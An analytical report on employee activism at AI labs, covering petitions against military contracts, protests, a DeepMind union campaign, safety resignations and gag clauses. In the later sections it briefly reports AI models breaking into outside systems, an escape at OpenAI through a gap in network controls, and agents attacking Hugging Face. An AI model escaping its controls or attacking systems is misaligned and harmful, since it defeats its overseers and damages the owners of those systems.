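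That change of strategy is the most convincing explanation. In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by letting a small contract expire, when its leaders were unsure how much military work they wanted. In 2026 the signatories asked it to give up a business that management had spent years trying to win. Layoffs and closed forums made the staff easier to ignore, but even a petition as large as the first might have failed.

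### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In a joint letter in February, "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI accused the Pentagon of negotiating with each company separately and playing on each one's worry that its rival would yield. The tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reports. They called on both companies' leaders not to allow their models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

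The reasoning is sound within limits, because a lab can hold out much more easily if it knows its rivals will refuse too. A public letter can give each company some evidence of how the other's employees feel.

But the employees could not commit their executives to anything, and the Pentagon already had another supplier in xAI, which had agreed to classified work earlier that week, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. A formal pact between the companies might also have run into antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed work until the city paid them more. A joint refusal on ethical grounds might fare better than one about pay, but company lawyers would be nervous about it.

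The letter had just over 200 signatures on the evening of 26 February, more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Engadget counted over 450 the next day. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reports 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. The total was nearly 900 by 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, written after the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, gives a total of almost 1,000.

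The organisers, who worked for neither company, checked that every signatory was a current employee. About half kept their names off the public list. Anonymity probably increased the number of signatures but weakened the threat, since managers can't tell whether an anonymous signatory would be hard to replace.

Altman told OpenAI's staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. That night OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon. More than half of the signatures seem to have come after the announcement, so the letter became a protest against the outcome it was meant to prevent. OpenAI could still say it had done what the signatories asked, because they had told it to refuse two uses of its models, not to refuse a contract, and it maintained that the deal's terms excluded both uses.

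On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Nolan reports that they signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness in science and industry. Their employers could tolerate this more easily than a petition, because the signatories were defending any supplier's freedom to refuse without asking their own companies to refuse. Dean's support evidently didn't commit Google to anything, since the company signed with the Pentagon seven weeks later. There is no sign that the brief swayed either court.

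### Who changed OpenAI's contract?

OpenAI's amendment of 2 March is the closest the joint letter came to success, but staff were only one source of pressure. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT, and lawyers and journalists were criticizing in detail the contract language OpenAI had published. All of this happened between a Friday night and the following Monday, so the order of events doesn't show how much each source of pressure contributed to the amendment.

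The signatories had objected to mass surveillance in general, but the amendment's new sentence about purchased data closed a specific gap that legal critics had found in the published terms. Those critics probably influenced what OpenAI changed, while angry customers and employees gave it a reason to act that weekend.

More employees signed a staff letter at Google than at OpenAI, and legal experts thought Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's. But Google faced no comparable customer boycott and is not known to have changed anything. This suggests that staff pressure alone would not have been enough at OpenAI either. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI depends heavily on ChatGPT subscribers, who can cancel quickly, while Google has many other sources of income. OpenAI was also more exposed to pressure from its own employees, since the 93 who had signed by 28 February were about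 1% of its workforce, three times the proportion at Google.

### Protests over Israeli contracts

In 2024 some Google employees went beyond letters to press the company to withdraw from Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April they held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people.

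Google dismissed 28 employees the next day, and the organisers counted about 50 dismissals in all. The company said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, and that protesters had defaced property and physically impeded colleagues. Some of those dismissed said they had only watched or talked to the protesters, and a group of dismissed employees complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to act together.

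Google had a fair case for disciplining people who occupied an executive's office, since no employer has to let protesters stop others from working. If it also dismissed bystanders, that would be much harder to defend. Either way, other employees learned from the dismissals that they could lose their jobs for protesting, and anyone deciding whether to sign the 2026 letters would have remembered it. The protesters' demand was also difficult to meet, since Israeli officials had said in 2021 that the contract prevented the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott.

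Microsoft's employees used similar tactics, and the company dismissed several of them, including two who had joined a sit-in in president Brad Smith's office in August 2025. But a month later, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Smith said Microsoft's review had found evidence supporting parts of that reporting, and that the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

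Smith thanked the Guardian but did not thank the protesters. Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited this use, so the company could act on the newspaper's evidence by enforcing its own rule. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, which the protesters wanted it to end. Some of the Guardian's evidence came from leaked company documents and interviews with employees, so staff probably achieved more as sources than by occupying an office. An earlier review, which Microsoft announced in May that year, had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza.

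### The letter that brought Altman back

The most successful staff letter at an AI lab was about who should run the company. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman was back by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

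The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was unusually strong because nearly all of them joined it, they had somewhere to go, and they could leave within days. Without them, OpenAI would have been worth very little to the board or anyone else. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return. Microsoft's job offer made the threat believable, but Business Insider later reported that many employees did not want to work there, so part of the threat may have been a bluff.

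Employees also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and the collapse of the company would have made their shares almost worthless.

Employees surely had motives besides money. Many trusted Altman, the board had given them hardly any explanation, and it must have been uncomfortable to be one of the few who did not sign. But they also stood to gain financially if the protest succeeded, whereas employees who sign a letter against a Pentagon contract are asking their company to give up revenue.

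The case also complicates the idea that powerful employees will hold a lab to its commitments. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to protect the mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, perhaps badly, and the staff defeated the board. The staff may have been right about Altman, but afterwards nobody could be confident that the board could use that power again against shareholders' wishes.

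### A union at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London have decided they need a permanent organisation rather than another petition. Their campaign began in February 2025, after Google deleted its promise not to build AI for weapons. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would give the union a right to negotiate for all the staff it covers. Only existing union members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

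The CWU and a second union, Unite, then wrote to management. The workers wanted Google to restore the deleted promise, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says they aim to stop Israel and the US military from using their technology. According to the CWU, the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini.

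DeepMind's leaders rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the offer opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, before the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee. The committee is an independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union.

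The talks failed, and the unions applied to the committee on 12 November. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said that management had treated the matter as an "administrative box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had acted in good faith and listened to staff both for and against a union.

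The unions applied two weeks after the rules changed in their favour. Under *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications from 30 October, they need to show only that 10% of the workers in the proposed group are members. If the committee then holds a ballot, a simple majority of those voting is enough. Steinhorn puts the group at 1,200 people, though other reports put it at about 1,000. On the larger figure, the unions need 120 members to meet the 10% threshold, and if half the staff vote, 301 votes would win. Under the old rules, they would also have needed support from 40% of the whole group, or 480 people.

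Another new rule gives unions the right to enter workplaces to recruit. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google has agreed to admit a different union, Prospect, to its British offices, where Google employs more than 7,000 people. Prospect also hopes to win recognition and wants a say in how Google introduces AI at work. This could cause trouble for the DeepMind campaign, because if two unions make competing applications for overlapping groups and both have 10% membership, the committee has to reject both.

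### Could a union win the right to refuse?

Winning the ballot would not give DeepMind's staff a right to refuse military projects, because the committee can order an employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management now argues that staff cannot bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. That is largely right as a description of what the law can force on the company. A company statement in May, quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), also referred to pay, hours and holidays, as does Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*.

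DeepMind is free to agree to more, however, and a recognised union would be better placed to ask. It would have regular meetings with management and could organise a strike ballot. British law protects strikes over employment terms but not over an employer's politics, and it is uncertain which category a demand like this one falls into. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped a union from blocking the BBC's broadcast of a football final to apartheid South Africa. One of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that the union might have had a lawful dispute if it had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such work. DeepMind's staff are asking for something very similar. But a later judge warned that a union can't turn an unrelated quarrel into an employment dispute just by demanding a new term.

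An individual right to refuse would also achieve less than a ban on military contracts. Google could assign a project to someone more willing, and a researcher who improves Gemini in general can't easily withhold that work from the military. The right would protect the employee's conscience, but it would obstruct a project only if enough people with the same rare skills refused to work on it. Management could reasonably worry about running a company in which each employee decides which customers to serve. A narrow right, limited to work designed for weapons or surveillance, would be much easier for Google to accept.

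The staff have leverage because researchers like DeepMind's are scarce. Steinhorn was also told that management had become more cautious towards the union after a former researcher publicly criticised the company's military work and employment contracts. On 1 December she reported that a vote was coming soon, but gave no date. The committee normally has ten working days to decide whether to accept an application, then up to 20 more to help the two sides agree on which workers the union would represent, and it can extend both periods. A ballot before the new year therefore looked unlikely.

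Some organisers want to move quickly because they expect companies will soon claim that automation can replace researchers too. If the committee accepts the application and the unions lose the ballot, the unions can't apply again for substantially the same group of workers for three years.

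## Resignations and what follows them

Employees who fail to change a lab's decision from inside can resign and say publicly why. Since 2024, staff have done so at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, over grievances including a team's computing budget, military contracts and the possible extinction of humanity. The most recent warnings have reached a far larger audience than the early ones. It is harder to show that the warnings changed what the labs did, partly because several changes that might be credited to them came before the employees left.

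### How a resignation could hold a lab to account

People who leave can tell outsiders what only insiders saw, such as a skipped test or a promise that managers never funded. They can also show that they are sincere by giving up unvested shares to speak out, since someone who did not believe the warning would have little reason to do so. This is convincing only if they give up more than they could gain from publicity or a new job, and even a sincere warning may be wrong.

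When an employee resigns, the lab also loses skills it may struggle to replace. The resignation can lead to press coverage and questions from politicians, which may harm the company more than the loss of one employee.

How a lab can respond to a resignation depends on the complaint. If the researcher says that the lab broke a promise, the lab can start keeping it. But if the researcher thinks that no company should be building the technology, a new safety committee would not satisfy them, because they want the lab to stop.

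| Who left | Main objection | What outsiders learned | What happened in the following months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | His team had struggled for computing power | A board safety committee, questions from senators, more departures |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | No specific incident | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
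| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising would wear down promises to users | Little | OpenAI went on testing advertisements |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI rushed the Pentagon deal | A senior manager thought so too | No known further change to the contract |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The race to self-improving AI is reckless | Senior staff shared his fears | Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress |
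| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Too little care for the risks | Little beyond known incidents | OpenAI continued security work it had already begun |
| Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Military contracts with the US and Israel | Little about the contracts | No known change to either contract |

### OpenAI in May 2024

Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote on 17 May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put safety first, as it had said it would, rather than stop building advanced AI. His most useful disclosure was that his team had been short of computing power, a specific claim that reporters could check against OpenAI's public pledge.

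Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. On 28 May OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left the committee in September, when OpenAI said it could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In the meantime, five senators had asked whether OpenAI would honour the computing pledge, and the company answered that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work in general, not just one team.

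Of the seven departures, Leike's is the most likely to have changed something, since the committee and the senators' questions both matched his complaints. But other events contributed too. Sutskever resigned the same week, a dispute over the company's exit agreements broke out days later, and the board had been under scrutiny since its failed attempt to remove Altman.

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. OpenAI therefore lost scarce expertise to a rival, which probably gives it a stronger incentive to keep its safety commitments than a critical post on social media does. The move also makes his resignation weaker evidence of sacrifice, since he went straight to another well-paid job in the same field.

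### Two exits in one week of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril, and not only from AI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he said the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". He named no decision he thought wrong and no rule Anthropic had broken, so outsiders had nothing to investigate. Anthropic told CNN it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety.

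About two weeks after Sharma left, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. The change must have been in preparation when he left, and he may have known about it, but he did not mention it in his letter. If he objected to it, the public would have learned far more from a sentence saying so than from the rest of the letter, and Anthropic would still have had time to reconsider.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who worked as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week and explained why in the New York Times. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT and had promised that they would not influence the model's answers. Hitzig expected OpenAI to keep that promise at first, but she worried that a business dependent on advertising would later have strong reasons to override its own rules. Her argument is an unusually clear account of how a commitment weakens, but because it was a prediction,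 OpenAI could continue with the advertisements without contradicting her.

### Caitlin Kalinowski and the Pentagon deal

Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware division for 16 months, resigned on 7 March 2026, eight days after the company announced its agreement with the Pentagon. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security. But she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation than they got, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). She called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost".

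OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but her complaint was mainly about how the company had reached the agreement. Altman had already conceded that the deal was "definitely rushed".

OpenAI strengthened the contract on 2 March, five days before Kalinowski resigned, so her resignation cannot explain the change. She may have argued for it internally, but there is no public evidence that she did. The customer backlash also began before she left. The Next Web reported that removals of the ChatGPT app had risen by 295% after the deal, and that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart.

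OpenAI also did not lose anyone it needed for the Pentagon work. Kalinowski had built up a laboratory in San Francisco where about 100 people collected data to train a robotic arm to do household tasks. Her departure hurt that programme, which was unrelated to her objection. Managers who sign a contract have little reason to fear resignations that damage a different part of the company.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

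Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

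Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. He said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Common Dreams, citing his interview with the Wall Street Journal, reported that he found the company's safety efforts earnest. He had come to oppose any company's attempt to build self-improving AI. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, which suggests that he exposed hidden wrongdoing, but he never claimed to have found any.

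He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so resigning cost him that equity. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would have looked like a conflict of interest if he had criticised only Anthropic. He told Axios he had worked at Anthropic for four months, but TechSpot dates his move to July 2026, which would make it about two. Either way, most of his three years' experience was at OpenAI.

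Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his main factual claim, that many executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they softened for the press. Some colleagues who could have denied this confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan clearly on track to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

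The support of the two current employees mattered more than the resignation, because they knew the company better and could still lose their jobs there. A third supporter, Joe Benton, had resigned about two weeks before Coxon's post, though he is sometimes listed as a current Anthropic researcher.

The endorsements are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. The AI critic Marcus (2026) drew this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought him well placed to describe opinion inside the labs, but considered some of his other claims speculative. Hubinger's estimate was consistent with earlier ones. Nolan pointed to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and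 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

### Did Coxon change Anthropic's course?

Anthropic first responded by pointing to its safeguards. Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Amodei then told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

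Coxon and Amodei disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that it might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Amodei was calling for restraint while running the company that was winning the race.

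Coxon probably affected the essay's reception more than its content, although the timing suggests that he prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". He had an obvious reason not to credit an employee who had just denounced the company, but four days is very little time to settle a position of that importance. paddo also describes the essay's launch as coordinated, with four chief executives involved in one news cycle.

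Anthropic had also started to act before Coxon left. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were pausing some evaluations after their models broke into outside systems that summer (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Anthropic's later steps, such as giving METR's evaluators near-employee access in October and delaying pretraining in November, fit the plan in Amodei's essay. They also followed months of security incidents and staff pressure, so Coxon's influence on them is impossible to measure.

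Politicians reacted within days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI development, but according to paddo he had started before Coxon resigned.

### Why one warning travelled further than the others

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Leike's received 6.1 million in 2024 and Sharma's about a million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Leike was far more senior than Coxon and made a more specific complaint, so neither seniority nor detail explains the difference.

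Public opinion had changed in the meantime. Lichtenberg cites a survey in which 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and notes that opposition to them barely registered when Leike left. Fortune (2026) also points to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, so he had evidently planned the announcement with reporters, as many people do when they leave with a message.

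Lichtenberg offers another explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People who keep hearing a claim find it more plausible and repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore weak evidence of whether he was right, but it helps explain why senators responded to him and not to Sharma.

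### David Robinson and nuclear-style safety

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In an essay for The Atlantic at the start of October, he wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary. He argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and that this no longer worked for more capable AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

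Robinson wanted AI labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of backup keep one mistake from causing a disaster. Three barriers that each fail independently one time in a hundred will all fail together only once in a million. AI is harder because a capable agent can search for weaknesses, and the same weakness may defeat more than one barrier. But the September escape at OpenAI, through a single gap in its network controls, had just shown how much the company lacked such layers.

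Robinson's complaint falls between Leike's and Coxon's. It did not depend on OpenAI having broken a particular promise, and he thought companies could learn to do this work safely from people who already knew how. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Most of this work had already begun. The company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay appeared, so that decision is weak evidence that Robinson influenced the company, unless he had pressed for it while he still worked there.

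### Sofia Liguori and military work

Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October over Google's existing government contracts. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI that routes electricity more efficiently, and later learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. In April, the day after Google's classified deal with the Pentagon, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

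Google's published list of forbidden uses, including weapons, was still in force when Liguori joined, so she could have argued that the company had broken a promise. She went further in her resignation letter, telling colleagues that she no longer believed the technology would have a net positive effect on society, and that racing to deploy AI agents in the present circumstances would "definitely be a net evil". Ending both contracts would not fully address those objections.

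Her objection is easier to verify than Coxon's because it concerns existing contracts and doesn't depend on a forecast. It received far less attention, and Google is not known to have changed either contract.

### Should worried staff leave?

On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing a dangerous race enough, because they sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that he had himself once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

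Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he said Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in recruiting researchers who leave, but the advice is also more practical because they can continue to work on safety there.

He conceded that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described his colleagues as caught between the usual argument for staying, that less conscientious people would replace them, and the risk of taking part in enormous harm.

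The replacement argument is much stronger for some jobs than for others. A person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release can make a large difference by caring more about safety than their replacement would. A pretraining researcher like Coxon mostly makes models more capable, and a careless successor would do roughly the same work. So the argument gives him little reason to stay, unless he hopes to move into a role with more influence over safety.

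Resignations can weaken opposition inside a lab, and the effect grows as more objectors leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 safety staff, of whom 30 would openly oppose a dangerous release. Twenty of those 30 resign, and the lab replaces them with people who are as likely to object as the original 100 were. Six of the 20 replacements would object, so the number of objectors falls from 30 to 16. It would fall further if the resignations deterred the most cautious applicants.

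Resignations may have left decisions at OpenAI to people who care less about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. By the following spring, OpenAI had reportedly cut its testing times sharply. The departures may not explain that cut, because competition had also intensified and the safety staff had evidently not been winning many arguments before they left.

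Better evidence for staying comes from September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and said its own researchers had raised the concerns. Hubinger's support for Coxon also carried weight because he still worked at Anthropic. But managers may listen to insiders partly because they fear losing them. Andrew Freedman thought OpenAI's first training pause prevented departures. A threat to leave works only if some people are prepared to carry it out. OpenAI also made staying to object look riskier when it dismissed three safety researchers the day after Bengio's letter, for reasons they dispute.

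The most consequential exit so far gives both sides some support. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, partly over safety, and built a company that publishes more about its risks than most of its rivals. They also created one of the strongest competitors in the race that Coxon and Bengio want to slow. A safety-minded researcher who changes labs may both improve the new lab's safeguards and help it develop AI faster.

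Benton instead joined METR, which checks the labs from outside. He doubts that governments will restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. METR's evaluators still depend on access that the labs grant, but they do not have to help build the models in return. This may be the best answer to the dilemma for someone skilled at finding flaws in safety arguments, although METR can employ only a tiny fraction of the people who face it.

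Retention figures do not settle the dispute. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, calculated in 2025 that Anthropic still employed 80% of its recruits after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Staff may have stayed at Anthropic because they trusted its commitments or because the company's value was rising quickly. The figures do not separate safety researchers from other staff, and they predate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

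### Working out what a resignation caused

Public resignations are a small and unrepresentative sample of departures. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. If it lost a third of them over two years, as SignalFire's rate for recruits would suggest, about 250 people left, and only a small fraction publicly cited safety. Some of the others surely had worries but kept quiet because they had signed restrictive agreements, wanted another job in the industry or disliked publicity. Most of them probably left for ordinary reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how many people are in each group, so a run of public resignations does not show that more staff are losing confidence. After Coxon, people may just have become more willing to explain why they left.

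The sample also leaves out employees who threatened to resign and stayed because the company gave way. Public exits mostly come from disputes in which persuasion had already failed, so they probably make staff look less influential than they are.

What follows a resignation usually has several causes. In the autumn of 2026 the labs faced resignations, security failures, a federal investigation, hostile public opinion and, in Anthropic's case, a share offering. Each made the others more damaging. The Hugging Face attack made Coxon's warning more alarming, and the warning may have kept the attack in the news longer.

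Dates can at least rule out some explanations, as they do for Kalinowski and the amended Pentagon contract. A change that follows a resignation is stronger evidence of the resignation's influence if it matches what the person asked for. OpenAI's safety committee matches what Leike asked for fairly well. Amodei's essay only partly matches what Coxon wanted, since Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. Stronger proof would require internal records of what managers had planned before the resignation and what they decided after it.

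## Secrecy clauses, dismissals and whistleblower law

Much of what the public knows about promises AI labs have neglected came from employees who talked to reporters. Whether others can safely do the same depends on the contracts they signed, how their company treats people who talk, and whether a statute protects what they want to say. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed away from contracts that restricted criticism for life. Whistleblower law has also improved, but it mainly covers illegal conduct and serious danger, and a lab can break many of its promises without breaking the law or creating serious danger.

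### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike explained why he had left OpenAI, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to give up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

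The agreement was especially effective because those who signed it were banned from mentioning it. An outsider who heard no complaints from former staff could not tell whether they were content or had signed away the right to complain.

Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the episode embarrassing and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading every clause. OpenAI never used the power, but the threat of losing their life savings can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

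Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency.

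### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind or still did. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because "they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

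1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that an employee has already earned.
2. Current and former staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

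The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed. An employee who misjudges this could reveal a security flaw or a valuable design. The signatories accepted part of this objection and said that employees should first try an anonymous channel once an adequate one existed. OpenAI had by then abandoned the practice behind the first principle, but no leading lab is known to have accepted the fourth as written.

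In August, two of the signatories, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote to California's leaders about SB 1047, a bill that would have protected lab employees who reported serious risks. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they had joined the company to make its "incredibly powerful AI systems" safe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed SB 53, which contains a narrower protection.

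### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google kept a similar term in its own agreements despite the reaction to OpenAI's. When Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts, she made public the employment agreement it used for researchers. According to Steinhorn, the agreement bars them for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Liguori told Steinhorn that criticism is not disparagement. She looked into other frontier labs' terms and found none as restrictive.

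OpenAI presented its terms when employees left, whereas DeepMind included its terms in the employment contract. Liguori knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus when she joined, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). She had therefore given up the right to criticise the company before she knew what she would object to. OpenAI could have penalised former employees by cancelling their equity itself, while Google would have had to go to court. A lawsuit would have brought Google bad publicity, but few people want to risk being sued by a company worth trillions of dollars. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for dismissal, but that a lawsuit was a different kind of risk.

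Google retreated in stages. By 5 November it said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) described the change for new hires as still to come. Researchers with older contracts wanted theirs changed too, and Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reported growing frustration in the London office. Breese reported that a Google executive told British staff that week that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. By 1 December Google was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively, according to Steinhorn, who credits Liguori's campaign.

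Until Google makes that amendment, its staff have only an assurance. An English court would probably not let Google sue someone who had relied on the assurance when speaking out, but Google could withdraw it for future criticism by giving reasonable notice. As reported, the assurance also does not protect people who still work there.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

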